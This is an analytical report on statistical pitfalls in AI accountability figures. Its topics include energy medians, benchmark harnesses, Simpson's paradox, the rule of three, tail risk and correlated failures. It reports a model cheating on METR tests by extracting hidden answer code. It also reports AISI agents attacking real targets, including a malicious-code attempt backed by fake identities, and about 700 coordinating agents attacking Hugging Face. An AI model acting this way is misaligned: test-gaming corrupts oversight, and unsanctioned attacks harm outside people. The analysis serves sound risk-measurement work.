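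The figure can also change sharply when the middle prompt moves from one model to another. Suppose one model uses 0.2 watt-hours per prompt and another uses 2. If the first model's share of prompts rises from 49% to 51%, the figure produced by Google's method falls by 90%, although the mean falls by only about 3%. Elsworth and colleagues report that energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in a year, and they credit most of this to better models. Much of that reduction is probably real, but readers can't tell how far the mean fell.

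Google chose the median because a small number of prompts use far more energy than the rest, and their effect on the mean varies a lot over time. This is a good reason if the aim is to tell users how much energy a typical prompt uses. But a government planning electricity supply needs the total or the mean. Google must have the data for both, since its method starts from each model's total energy and number of prompts.

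Most critics objected to other choices. Windows Central reports that Shaolei Ren, whose research Google's paper cites, accused the company of "hiding the critical information" because its water figure leaves out the water that power stations use to generate the electricity. Ren and another researcher, Alex de Vries-Gao, also objected to Google's market-based method of calculating carbon emissions, which gives a company credit for the clean electricity it buys. Google's average for 2024 was 94 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour by that method, but 345 grams based on the emissions of the local grids. Using the second figure would raise the median prompt's emissions from about 0.03 grams to about 0.09.

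PC Gamer points out that the figure of 0.24 watt-hours per prompt omits training, and notes that the French developer Mistral put the emissions from training its Large 2 model at 20.4 kilotons of carbon dioxide. The criticism is fair if someone presents 0.24 watt-hours as all the energy behind a prompt. But a per-prompt figure for training would require dividing the training energy by the total number of prompts the model will ever answer, which nobody knows until the company retires the model.

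Google's defenders emphasise that its data are much better than earlier data. In *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, Mytton stresses that Google metered the energy use of its live service, although it calculated carbon and water from company-wide averages. In *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*, Masley objects to the press criticism and calls Google's study the most comprehensive so far on individual prompts. They have a point, because Google described its exclusions and emission factors well enough for a reader to redo the carbon calculation. But Google's paper gives neither the mean nor the total, so a reader can't correct for the choice of average.

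Google's figure is even harder to compare with OpenAI's. In June 2025 Sam Altman wrote that an average ChatGPT prompt uses about 0.34 watt-hours, but he didn't explain what this included or how OpenAI had calculated it. Google's figure for Gemini is a median rather than an average, so the higher figure for ChatGPT doesn't necessarily mean that it uses more energy.

When companies publish nothing, though, people rely on worse numbers. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) traces the origin of the popular claim that a ChatGPT request uses 3 watt-hours, ten times as much as a Google search. The claim combined a remark by the chairman of Alphabet, which doesn't run ChatGPT, with a figure for searches from a 2009 blog post. Of 100 news articles the paper examined, 53 repeated the 3 watt-hours or the comparison with a search. A documented median is much better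 than such a claim, even if it suits the company that chose it.

### How to score a model that cheats

The scoring rule can change a test result as much as the choice of average changes an energy figure. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

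To see why cheating matters so much, suppose a model solves five of ten tasks honestly, cheats on three and fails two. It scores 50% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 71% if the testers discard those three tasks. METR's own results differed far more:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
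| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The rule also changes the model's rank. At 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. It would be far ahead of both at 270 hours.

There is a case for each rule. An employer who wants work done properly should count cheating as failure. Someone worried about what a model could do against its developer's wishes might count it as success, because finding hidden source code takes skill. Discarding attempts that involved cheating avoids judging them either way, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have revealed most about Sol's limits. Under METR's standard rule, a model that cheats more gets a lower score even if it is no less capable.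 The score also depends on how much cheating the testers detect, because any they miss counts as success.

METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. A table of standard figures would have had one cell for this result, and 11.3 would have looked as reliable there as any other entry.

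### One model, two test set-ups

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. Both were for ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the model has to work out for itself. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation reports that Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software around a model that controls what it can remember and which tools it can use.

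ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model choose which notes to keep. The "provider adapter" harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations instead of leaving Astra to rely on its notes. The adapter had such a large effect that Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none.

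OpenAI had argued against the standard harness five weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its researchers explained that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When they kept the reasoning and condensed the old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. They pointed out that ChatGPT already works this way, so the standard harness tested the model in conditions few customers would use.

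Both sides have a good argument. ARC Prize wants to compare models under identical conditions, and OpenAI wants to know what its product can do. For a report on risk, the higher score usually matters more. The adapter relies on documented features that any software developer can use, so a regulator who saw only 62.7% would underestimate what people can do with Astra. But if companies reported only their best scores, the regulator couldn't tell how much of the difference between two models came from their harnesses. The best solution is to publish both results with clear labels, as ARC Prize now does.

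TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people wrongly compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW admits that its launch coverage made the same mistake. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, still an eightfold rise.

TNW also reports *Fortune*'s finding that OpenAI changed five figures in its launch post after publishing it. The hallucination rate listed for Astra, for instance, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a data company, told *Fortune* that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch, and suggested requiring companies to state what changed whenever they revise a published figure. A rule for standard figures should include that requirement, since otherwise only readers who saved the first version would notice the change.

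### How many people use Zalando?

The European Union's Digital Services Act uses a disputed count to decide which companies have extra legal duties. The duties apply to "very large online platforms", which have at least 45 million average monthly active recipients in the EU. According to Out-Law News, companies average the number over six months and have had to publish it since February 2023. Courthouse News reports that anyone who has contact with a platform's content counts as a recipient, even if they don't buy anything.

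Zalando, a fashion retailer based in Berlin, sells its own goods and also lets other companies sell through its site. Only the part with outside sellers is an online platform under the Act. Zalando published one user number for the whole site, more than 83 million, and another for the part with outside sellers. In court, it put the second number at about 30 million, which would have kept it below the threshold.

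Zalando had based the 30 million on the value of outside sellers' sales, which is a weak measure of how many people saw those sellers' products. A visitor who looks at twenty products from outside sellers and then buys Zalando's own shoes adds nothing to those sellers' sales. Zalando couldn't count such visitors directly, because some products had a single page for all sellers, and customers learned who the seller was only after choosing a size.

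The General Court ruled for the European Commission on 3 September 2025. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal* (2025) explains that the Commission was entitled to treat all 83 million as exposed to the outside sellers' information because Zalando couldn't identify which of them were. The true number was probably between 30 and 83 million, and nobody has established whether it was above 45 million.

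AI rules could use a similar default. If a developer's logs don't show whether an agent had permission for an action, the developer would have to count the action as unauthorised. The count would be too high at first, but the developer could reduce it by keeping better records. The default wouldn't help with actions that are missing from the logs.

A regulator can also do the counting itself. To set the fees that large platforms pay for their supervision, the Commission estimated every platform's users by one method, using data from outside companies. A week after the Zalando ruling, the same court annulled the fee decisions for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025), the counting method was an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated act, a more formal type of legislation,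 rather than in an annex to each decision. The court left the fees in place for up to a year after its judgments became final so that the Commission could correct the procedure. MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026) reports new cases in which Meta, Google, Amazon, TikTok and Stripchat object to the user metrics, among other things.

Some companies don't publish their actual figure. Pexels, a stock photo site, states only that its average number of users for January to June 2026 was "below 45 million". A site with 1 million users and one with 44 million could both make that statement. A rule on AI figures should require the actual value, even where only crossing a threshold has legal consequences.

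### What a common rule has to fix

Training compute is probably the most thoroughly discussed figure in AI regulation, and even there the details are difficult. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* sets out how its authors think developers should measure it. The Forum is an industry body that leading developers founded. Its main recommendations are to:

- count every numerical operation equally, whatever its precision
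- leave out recomputation, where a developer repeats calculations to save memory
- leave out versions of the model that the developer discards
- count models separately unless the developer has trained them together at some stage
- accept approximations that change the total by less than 5%

These rules make sense if compute is a proxy for a model's capability, because repeating a calculation or working on a discarded version doesn't make the model more capable. The same exclusions would be wrong for energy use, because the excluded work also consumes electricity, and for a company's total research effort, which includes its failures. Whoever writes a counting rule therefore has to decide what the figure is for before deciding what to count. The safety share in the earlier section varied tenfold for the same reason.

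The Forum accepts two ways of calculating the total. A developer can use a formula based on the model's design, or multiply the time its chips ran by their maximum speed. A common version of the formula multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and by six. For a model with 500 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, it gives

$$6 \times (5 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 4.5 \times 10^{25}$$

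Chips rarely run at full speed. If they averaged 40% of their maximum during this training run, the second method would give about 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is above the American threshold of 10²⁶, while the first method would put the same model below it. The Forum describes the formula as more precise and often preferable, and suggests the chip method mainly for initial estimates. A legal rule would have to specify which method decides a borderline case.

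The Forum also lets developers choose which variant of a model to report. When several variants exceed a threshold, it recommends reporting only the best of them every six months. "Best" can mean the highest score on a public or private benchmark, or the developer's overall judgement. The variant that writes the best code may not be the one that gives the most help with a biological weapon, so a developer could follow this advice and leave out the variant that matters most to a regulator.

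Incidents are harder to define than compute. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, discusses OpenAI's proposal that companies report "critical safety incidents", and warns that defining the term could take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, and four years later officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report. Khan argues that whether such a system captures real events or "collapses into noise or nothing" depends on the definition.

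It might be easier to report counts at several thresholds than to agree on one. Suppose a developer records 1,000 unauthorised actions in a year, of which 100 cause more than $1,000 of damage, 10 cause more than $100,000, and one causes more than $10 million. Depending on the threshold, its count could be 1,000, 100, 10 or 1. If developers publish all four counts, readers can compare companies at whichever level they care about, and legislators don't have to agree on the meaning of "critical" first. Some harms, such as a loss of personal data, would need a separate scale because they are hard to express in dollars.

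Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and Khan notes that its developer can't observe incidents once the weights are public. The developer might report zero incidents while a competitor reports 40, so the rule should require developers to report "not observable" instead of zero for open-weight models.

Any rule that requires companies to report an average should also require the total and the number of cases. Readers could then calculate the mean themselves and combine figures from several companies without giving a small company the same weight as a large one. Adding the median and a high percentile would show how uneven the cases are, although these can still miss rare events. In the example of ten requests, a company would publish a total of 51.8 watt-hours, a count of ten, a median of 0.2 and a maximum of 50, so readers could see that one request used almost all the energy.

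### When the rule itself goes out of date

The most common objection to fixed rules is that AI changes too fast for them. A definition of energy per prompt from 2023 would have been written for a person typing a question, and would be a very poor fit for an agent that works for two hours. Tests become outdated even faster. METR already considers its tasks unreliable for time horizons as long as 270 hours, and Astra has come close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. If a law had made either test compulsory, companies might have to keep reporting results that no longer distinguish one model from another.

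Regulators could give each method a version number. When they change a method, companies would report under both versions for a year and recalculate their older figures under the new one. Companies could do this for any figure they can recalculate from stored records. For example, METR produced all three of its estimates for Sol from the same test runs, and Google calculated its energy figure in two ways from the same machines.

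Past figures can't be recalculated if nobody kept the necessary data. Zalando couldn't reconstruct who had seen which seller's products, and a company can't go back a year to survey its staff about how they work. Recalculating test results requires running the old model again. A single run of Astra with ARC Prize's standard harness cost between $26,000 and $50,000, and the developer may have retired an older model by then. A versioned rule should therefore require companies to keep raw logs and access to old models for several years.

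When the older figures can't be recalculated, a statistician can use the year reported under both methods to link the two series. If the old method gives 4 and the new one gives 6 for the same quarter, multiplying the older figures by 1.5 puts them on roughly the same scale. This assumes the ratio between the methods was always the same, and it often wasn't. For example, the ratio between Google's two energy figures depends on how many machines are idle, which changes from month to month.

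Changing a binding rule is also slow. Khan points out that American agencies must consult the public and give reasons for each change, and the European fee cases show that courts will annul a method if officials adopt it by the wrong procedure. Khan also sees a risk in easy revision, because a body that constantly updates its standards is always open to influence from the companies that understand the technology best. Those companies would have good reason to support a new version that improved their figures.

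The objection applies much more to fixed tests than to fixed accounting rules. A definition of total electricity use, or of when an incident counts as discovered, could work for a decade with small corrections, while a capability test may last less than a year. Legislators could therefore put the accounting definitions into formal regulations and let a technical body choose the tests from a published list, with the version and harness reported beside every score. Results from a new test would start a new series rather than continue the old one.

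## How can a correct overall figure hide a serious risk?

Even if every developer counted the same way, the safer of two developers could report the worse figure. Suppose developers A and B each answer a million requests in a month. Most requests are ordinary, such as a question about tax, but a few are dangerous, such as a question about making a toxin.

| | Harmful replies to ordinary requests | Harmful replies to dangerous requests | Overall rate |
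|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 990 of 990,000 (0.1%) | 2,000 of 10,000 (20%) | 0.299% |
| Developer B | 450 of 900,000 (0.05%) | 5,000 of 100,000 (5%) | 0.545% |

B is half as likely as A to give a harmful reply to an ordinary request, and a quarter as likely to give one to a dangerous request. Yet B's overall rate of harmful replies is nearly twice A's, because it receives ten times as many dangerous requests.

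### The mix of cases

Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It can happen when some cases are much riskier than others and two companies have different proportions of each.

One way to correct for this is to apply both companies' rates to the same mix of requests. With A's mix, B's overall rate would be about 0.1%, a third of A's. With B's mix, A's rate would be 2.09%, almost four times B's. B has the lower rate with either mix, but if A were better with ordinary requests and B with dangerous ones, the choice of mix could determine which company looked safer. Both companies would also have to agree on which requests are dangerous.

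Anyone who has to deal with the consequences of harmful replies needs the uncorrected figures, which show that B gave 5,450 and A gave 2,990. But the overall rate is a poor guide to how well each company's safeguards work.

The mix of requests can also distort a single company's figures over time. If A built its model into an email program and gained another million requests, none with a harmful reply, its overall rate would halve to 0.15% even though its safeguards hadn't changed. If A instead improved its safeguards and halved its rate of harmful replies to dangerous requests to 10%, but the dangerous share of its requests grew from 1% to 5%, its overall rate would double to about 0.6%.

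A British government test shows how much the mix of models matters. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which evaluates frontier models for the UK government, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven different models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs, an overall rate of 8.2%. AISI's counts imply that Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%). The other five models never did in their 44 runs combined.

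The 8.2% therefore depends on how often AISI ran each model. If it had run all seven equally often, the same per-model rates would have given about 3.4% overall. The per-model rates may also combine runs done under different conditions. In some runs, a mistake in AISI's instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. If one model had more of these runs than another, the mistake could explain part of the difference between their rates.

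### Small percentages of very large numbers

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. The company described such conversations as extremely rare. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculated that, with roughly 800 million weekly users, this percentage amounts to 1.2 million people every week. Another estimate, that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, amounts to 560,000 people. The two groups overlap, so adding the figures would count some people twice.

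A headcount and a rate can rank companies in opposite orders, as with the crisis referrals under California's SB 243. To estimate how many people might need its help, a crisis service needs the number of users as well as the percentage.

The unit and the period matter too. OpenAI also reported that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, a third of the percentage for users of the same service. And because the 0.15% covers a single week, it doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. That number could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the same people showed these signs every week, to about 62 million, if they were different people each week.

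OpenAI based its estimates on detailed guides, written with advice from clinicians, that describe what a sensitive conversation looks like. It acknowledged that to find a useful share of the real cases, its system also has to flag some harmless conversations. OpenAI compared this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Suppose a test finds 99% of ill people and wrongly flags 0.1% of healthy people. Among a million people, it would correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag about 1,000, so 91% of the people it flagged would be healthy.

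By the same arithmetic, the 1.2 million is quite uncertain. Assuming OpenAI simply counted the users its system flagged, the true number could be 800,000 if the system finds 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else, or 2 million if it finds half of real cases and wrongly flags 0.025% of everyone else. OpenAI's post gives neither error rate, though it warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve. Another post, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, says that when ChatGPT fails to block content it should have, it's usually because a classifier (an automated sorting system) underestimated how severe the content was. OpenAI doesn't say whether the same classifier produced the 0.15%, but if it did, the estimate is probably too low.

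The 1.2 million is also not a count of people whom ChatGPT harmed. Many people have suicidal thoughts, and a service with 800 million users will inevitably include some of them. To judge the risk from the product, a reader would need to know how many of the 1.2 million received a bad response. OpenAI estimated that responses short of its standards in this area had fallen by 65%, but did not report how common they had been before. A 65% reduction would still leave about 12,600 people receiving such a response each week if 3% of the 1.2 million had received one before, and 42,000 if 10% had.

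OpenAI published scores from a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. The new model met OpenAI's standards 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version of GPT-5. But OpenAI chose those conversations because models were likely to fail on them, and it cautioned that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so even a complete record of conversations would leave some doubt about which responses were bad.

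*ChatGPT*, an article on the German technology news site heise, questioned why OpenAI had compared the new model with the older GPT-4o in the clinicians' ratings but with the previous GPT-5 in the automated test. Because the baselines differ, a reader can't tell whether clinicians and software agree about how much the latest update helped. Such figures are also easy to misread. The article treats the 0.15% as a share of conversations and arrives at 1.2 million conversations a week, but OpenAI's figure is a share of users, who may each have had several conversations.

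### No failures in 10,000 tests

A developer that tests a model 10,000 times without a failure can truthfully report a failure rate of zero. But it would also have a 37% chance of seeing no failures if the true rate were one in 10,000. In general, if each test has the same probability *p* of failing and the tests are independent of one another, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* tests is

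$$(1-p)^n$$

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians often set this probability to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the *rule of three*, 10,000 tests without a failure give an upper limit of 0.03% on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, more than 95% of such test series would include at least one failure. In 100 million uses, a rate of 0.03% would mean 30,000 failures. The true number may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests can't rule out 30,000. To lower the limit to one failure in 100 million uses, the developer would need 300 million tests without a failure.

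A developer can look safer by testing less. Suppose one developer finds no failures in 300 tests and reports a rate of 0%, while another finds two in 100,000 and reports 0.002%. At 95% confidence, the first developer's true rate could be as high as 1%, while the second's is unlikely to be above about 0.006%. A rule that requires developers to report a failure rate should also require them to report the number of tests.

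The number of tests can also mislead. If a developer runs 100 prompts 100 times each, it can report 10,000 tests, but it has tried only 100 different prompts. Even if none of them caused a failure, up to 3% of real users' prompts might cause one.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn more from tests in which nothing goes wrong. A model may give different answers to the same prompt, so a prompt that it refuses in one test might still get a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts. The paper calls this chance the prompt's *elicitation probability*. Testers can estimate it by running the prompt many times or, with less computation, calculate it from the probabilities that the model assigns to the words of a particular harmful answer.

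Most of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger group of users will send more extreme prompts. Jones and colleagues found that these extremes tend to grow in a regular way. They write *Q*(*n*) for the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* reaches, and convert it to a score:

$$\psi(n) = -\ln(-\ln Q(n))$$

The score rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of *n*. Fitting the line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extending it gives an estimate of what will happen when many more people use the model.

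Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts shows that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10⁴, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 10³. The exponent fell by a quarter, from 4 to 3, as the prompts became ten times rarer. If it keeps falling by a quarter with each tenfold increase in rarity, it will reach 2.25 and then about 1.69. The worst prompt in 10,000 should therefore produce a harmful answer about once in 180 attempts, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 50. The developer might have seen no harmful answers in its test, but it would have good reason to expect some after release.

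Jones and colleagues tested the method on generated prompts asking for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the test sizes and models in that experiment. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, while a simpler statistical model did so 72% of the time. They also found that the overall risk can be high even if no single prompt is especially dangerous. For example, if each of 100,000 prompts has a 0.003% chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 95%.

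An error of a factor of ten is large, but a forecast of between 100 and 10,000 failures is much more useful to a regulator than a reported zero. The method's main weakness is that it assumes people will use the released model as the testers did, but attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail. The forecasts are also sensitive to which prompts happen to be in the test, and Jones and colleagues checked them only up to about 1,000 times as many queries as the test contained, far fewer than the billions that popular models receive.

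### The worst case

AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in its 10 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a publicly used open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. This attempt counts the same as every other action in the total, which would still be 19 if the agent had succeeded.

An incident count can fall while the damage grows. Suppose a developer has 200 incidents one year, with average damage of $1,000. The next year it has 100, of which 99 cause $1,000 each and one causes $50 million. The count has halved, but the total damage is about 250 times as high.

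Banks have the same difficulty with trading losses, and their standard measure, *value at risk*, has a similar blind spot. A bank's daily value at risk at the 95% level is the loss that it expects not to exceed on 95% of days. Suppose two portfolios lose no more than $10 million on 95 of 100 days, and on the other five days have these losses:

| | Losses on the five worst days ($ million) | Value at risk | Expected shortfall |
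|---|---|---|---|
| First portfolio | 11, 12, 13, 14, 15 | $10 million | $13 million |
| Second portfolio | 20, 50, 100, 400, 430 | $10 million | $200 million |

Value at risk marks where the worst 5% of days begin but doesn't measure how bad they are. *Expected shortfall* is the average loss on those days:

$$\text{ES}_{95} = \mathbb{E}[\,L \mid L > \text{VaR}_{95}\,]$$

where *L* is the day's loss and VaR₉₅ is the value at risk.

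JPMorgan Chase suffered losses of the second kind in 2012. A letter to bank regulators from the US Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (2013) describes how the bank's Chief Investment Office tripled a portfolio of credit derivatives, in effect bets on whether companies would repay their debts, from about $51 billion to $157 billion in three months. On most days the portfolio lost less than $10 million, but it lost $415 million on one day and $570 million on another. By the end of the year, its losses exceeded $6.2 billion.

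The bank's value at risk also failed because its staff changed the calculation. In January 2012 the office exceeded both its own limit and the limit for the entire bank on four consecutive days. It rushed through a new model instead of selling anything, and the portfolio's reported value at risk halved on the day the model took effect. Under the old model, the growing portfolio would have stayed above the limit. The bank went back to the old model in May. Replacing value at risk with expected shortfall wouldn't have solved this problem, because a model that makes large losses look unlikely will produce a low figure for both.

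AI developers could report a measure like expected shortfall, such as the average damage from the worst 5% of incidents. In the AISI case, though, this would have been close to zero, because AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Yet AISI also wrote that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. A severity measure therefore has to include what could have happened. If an attack had a one in ten chance of success and would have caused $50 million of damage, an assessor could record an expected loss of $5 million even though the attack failed. Both inputs would be rough guesses, but using them would be better than counting a near-disaster as zero.

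Past losses are also a weak guide to disasters that haven't happened yet. If a company has gone 20 quarters without a catastrophe, the chance of one could still be as high as about 14% per quarter, at 95% confidence. For such risks, regulators need tests and forecasts, because they can't wait for enough incidents to calculate an average.

### Failures that happen together

In July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work independently on a very difficult cybersecurity test. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them made contact through a secret message board and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Before METR's investigation, people had assumed that only one or two agents attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*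 (2026).

A report could count the event as one incident or as 700 misbehaving agents. It could also report the share of agents that misbehaved, which is 58% of those that were in contact, or about 2% of all agents if OpenAI ran 30,000 in total. None of these figures alone would show that the agents had acted together.

A rate per agent is easiest to interpret if agents fail independently. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1% chance of joining an attack on a given day. If they act independently, about 12 will join on a typical day, and the chance that 30 or more will join is less than one in 100,000. But if they all act alike, none join on 99 days out of 100, and all 1,200 join on the other. Both cases have the same average of 12 a day and the same rate of 1% per agent. A company that prepared for 12 rogue agents, or even 30, would be overwhelmed on the day all 1,200 joined.

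AI agents are much more likely than light bulbs to fail together. Many are copies of the same model with the same instructions, so they share the same weaknesses. They can also influence one another. In AISI's test, one agent left public instructions for reusing accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. The 9 runs in which Mythos 5 misbehaved are therefore not independent evidence. AISI says the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a single agent.

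Safeguards can also fail together. If three monitoring systems each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three. If they run on the same underlying model and miss the same attacks, 10% get past. A developer could truthfully report "three monitoring systems, each with a 90% detection rate" in either case, although 100 times as many attacks would get past in the second.

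Correlation also weakens the evidence from tests. When tests come in groups of *m*, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, *n* tests provide only as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Suppose the 10,000 clean tests came from 100 groups of 100 agents that could communicate, with a correlation of 0.1. They would be worth about 920 independent tests, and the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 0.33% instead of 0.03%. Unfortunately, a developer can't estimate the correlation from tests in which nothing failed. It would have to estimate it from earlier failures, or test large groups of agents together and see what happens.

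A company could reveal some of the hidden risk by reporting the largest number of agents involved in any single incident. For the attack on Hugging Face, that figure would have been about 700, which would alarm a reader far more than "one incident".

### Why overall figures are still useful

Describing individual cases instead of giving an overall figure makes it even easier to mislead people. From 100 million agent sessions, a developer could easily pick 100 in which its agent stopped and asked for permission, even if it usually didn't, and a critic could pick 100 in which it deleted somebody's files. If a rule requires the developer to count every session, neither can choose which ones to include. Someone who heard only about the fake identities in AISI's test might conclude that agents routinely behave this way, but AISI found no such action in 112 of the 122 runs.

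Overall figures also reveal gradual change better than reading individual conversations does. If harmful replies rise from 0.1% to 0.2% of a million requests, there are 1,000 more of them, but someone reading individual conversations probably wouldn't notice. Breakdowns would help with several of the problems above, but figures for small groups are noisy. An increase within one group may be due to chance, as with the smaller developer in the first section, which recorded only 3 actions.

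An inexact figure can still show a trend if its errors stay about the same from one measurement to the next. OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% could be wrong by a factor of two and still show whether such conversations are becoming more common. OpenAI makes a weaker version of this argument. It accepts that future figures may not be directly comparable with past ones because its tools will change, but still considers them an important way to track its direction and progress. Reporting under both the old and new methods for a year, as discussed in the previous section, would make that claim more convincing.

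The Senate letter contains good evidence in favour of risk figures, although JPMorgan's losses are often cited as a failure of them. Besides value at risk, the bank calculated how much each portfolio could lose over a year in very bad markets, at a 99% confidence level. At the end of February 2012, this figure for the Chief Investment Office was $6.3 billion, having risen by more than 300% in less than seven weeks. It was very close to the eventual loss. The bank had the figure in time to avoid the large trades it made in the second half of March, but a senior risk manager in the office dismissed it as "garbage".

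## Which breakdowns would expose the risk, and who should see them?

A breakdown exposes a risk only if it separates the dangerous cases from the rest. The invented developer in the first section had an overall rate of 3 serious unauthorised actions per million agent sessions. Splitting that rate by type of use gave 100 per million for internal use and about 1 per million for external use. Splitting it by day of the week might give about 3 per million every day, and a reader could conclude that nothing was wrong.

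### Seven ways to split a figure

| Breakdown | What an overall figure can hide |
|---|---|
| Risk domain | Safeguards that stop most requests for help with fraud but few for help with hacking |
| Severity | One disaster among hundreds of trivial incidents |
| Model version | A new version that misbehaves often but has had little use so far |
| Internal or external use | Frequent incidents among the developer's own agents |
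| Degree of autonomy | Failures that happen mostly when nobody is watching |
| Language | Safeguards that work in English but fail in Swahili |
| Age group | Harmful replies to teenagers, who are a minority of users |

Each of these needs its own counting rule. A breakdown by risk domain could use ARI's list of five: chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons; offensive cyber capability; automated AI research; harmful manipulation; and autonomy, which includes loss of control. But the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents belongs under both cyber capability and loss of control. Without a rule on whether to count such a case once or twice, two companies could file the same kind of incident under different headings.

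Autonomy has no natural unit, but developers could report how long an agent works between human checks, in bands such as under a minute, up to an hour, and longer. They could usually measure this from their logs, but they couldn't tell from those logs whether the person who clicked "approve" had read anything. Age is even harder to measure, because developers often have only what users tell them or software's estimate based on their behaviour. Any breakdown by age needs a row for "unknown", which can become large, as New York's experience with hiring software shows.

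### New York's rules for hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that screens job applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP).

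DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation. For a tool that selects people, the auditor works out the share of each group that the tool selects and compares it with the group that does best:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the overall median. The auditor does the calculation by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. American enforcement agencies often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law doesn't require any particular result.

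DCWP's worked example has 2,571 applicants of known sex and race. Women's ratio is 0.979, so the tool appears to treat the sexes almost equally. By race, the lowest ratio is 0.84, for Black applicants. In the table that combines race and sex, Black men have a ratio of 0.806 and Native American women 0.789, the only ratio below 0.8. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 published audits and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. All of those low ratios came from the breakdowns by race or by race and sex together, so a law that required only a breakdown by sex would have revealed none of them.

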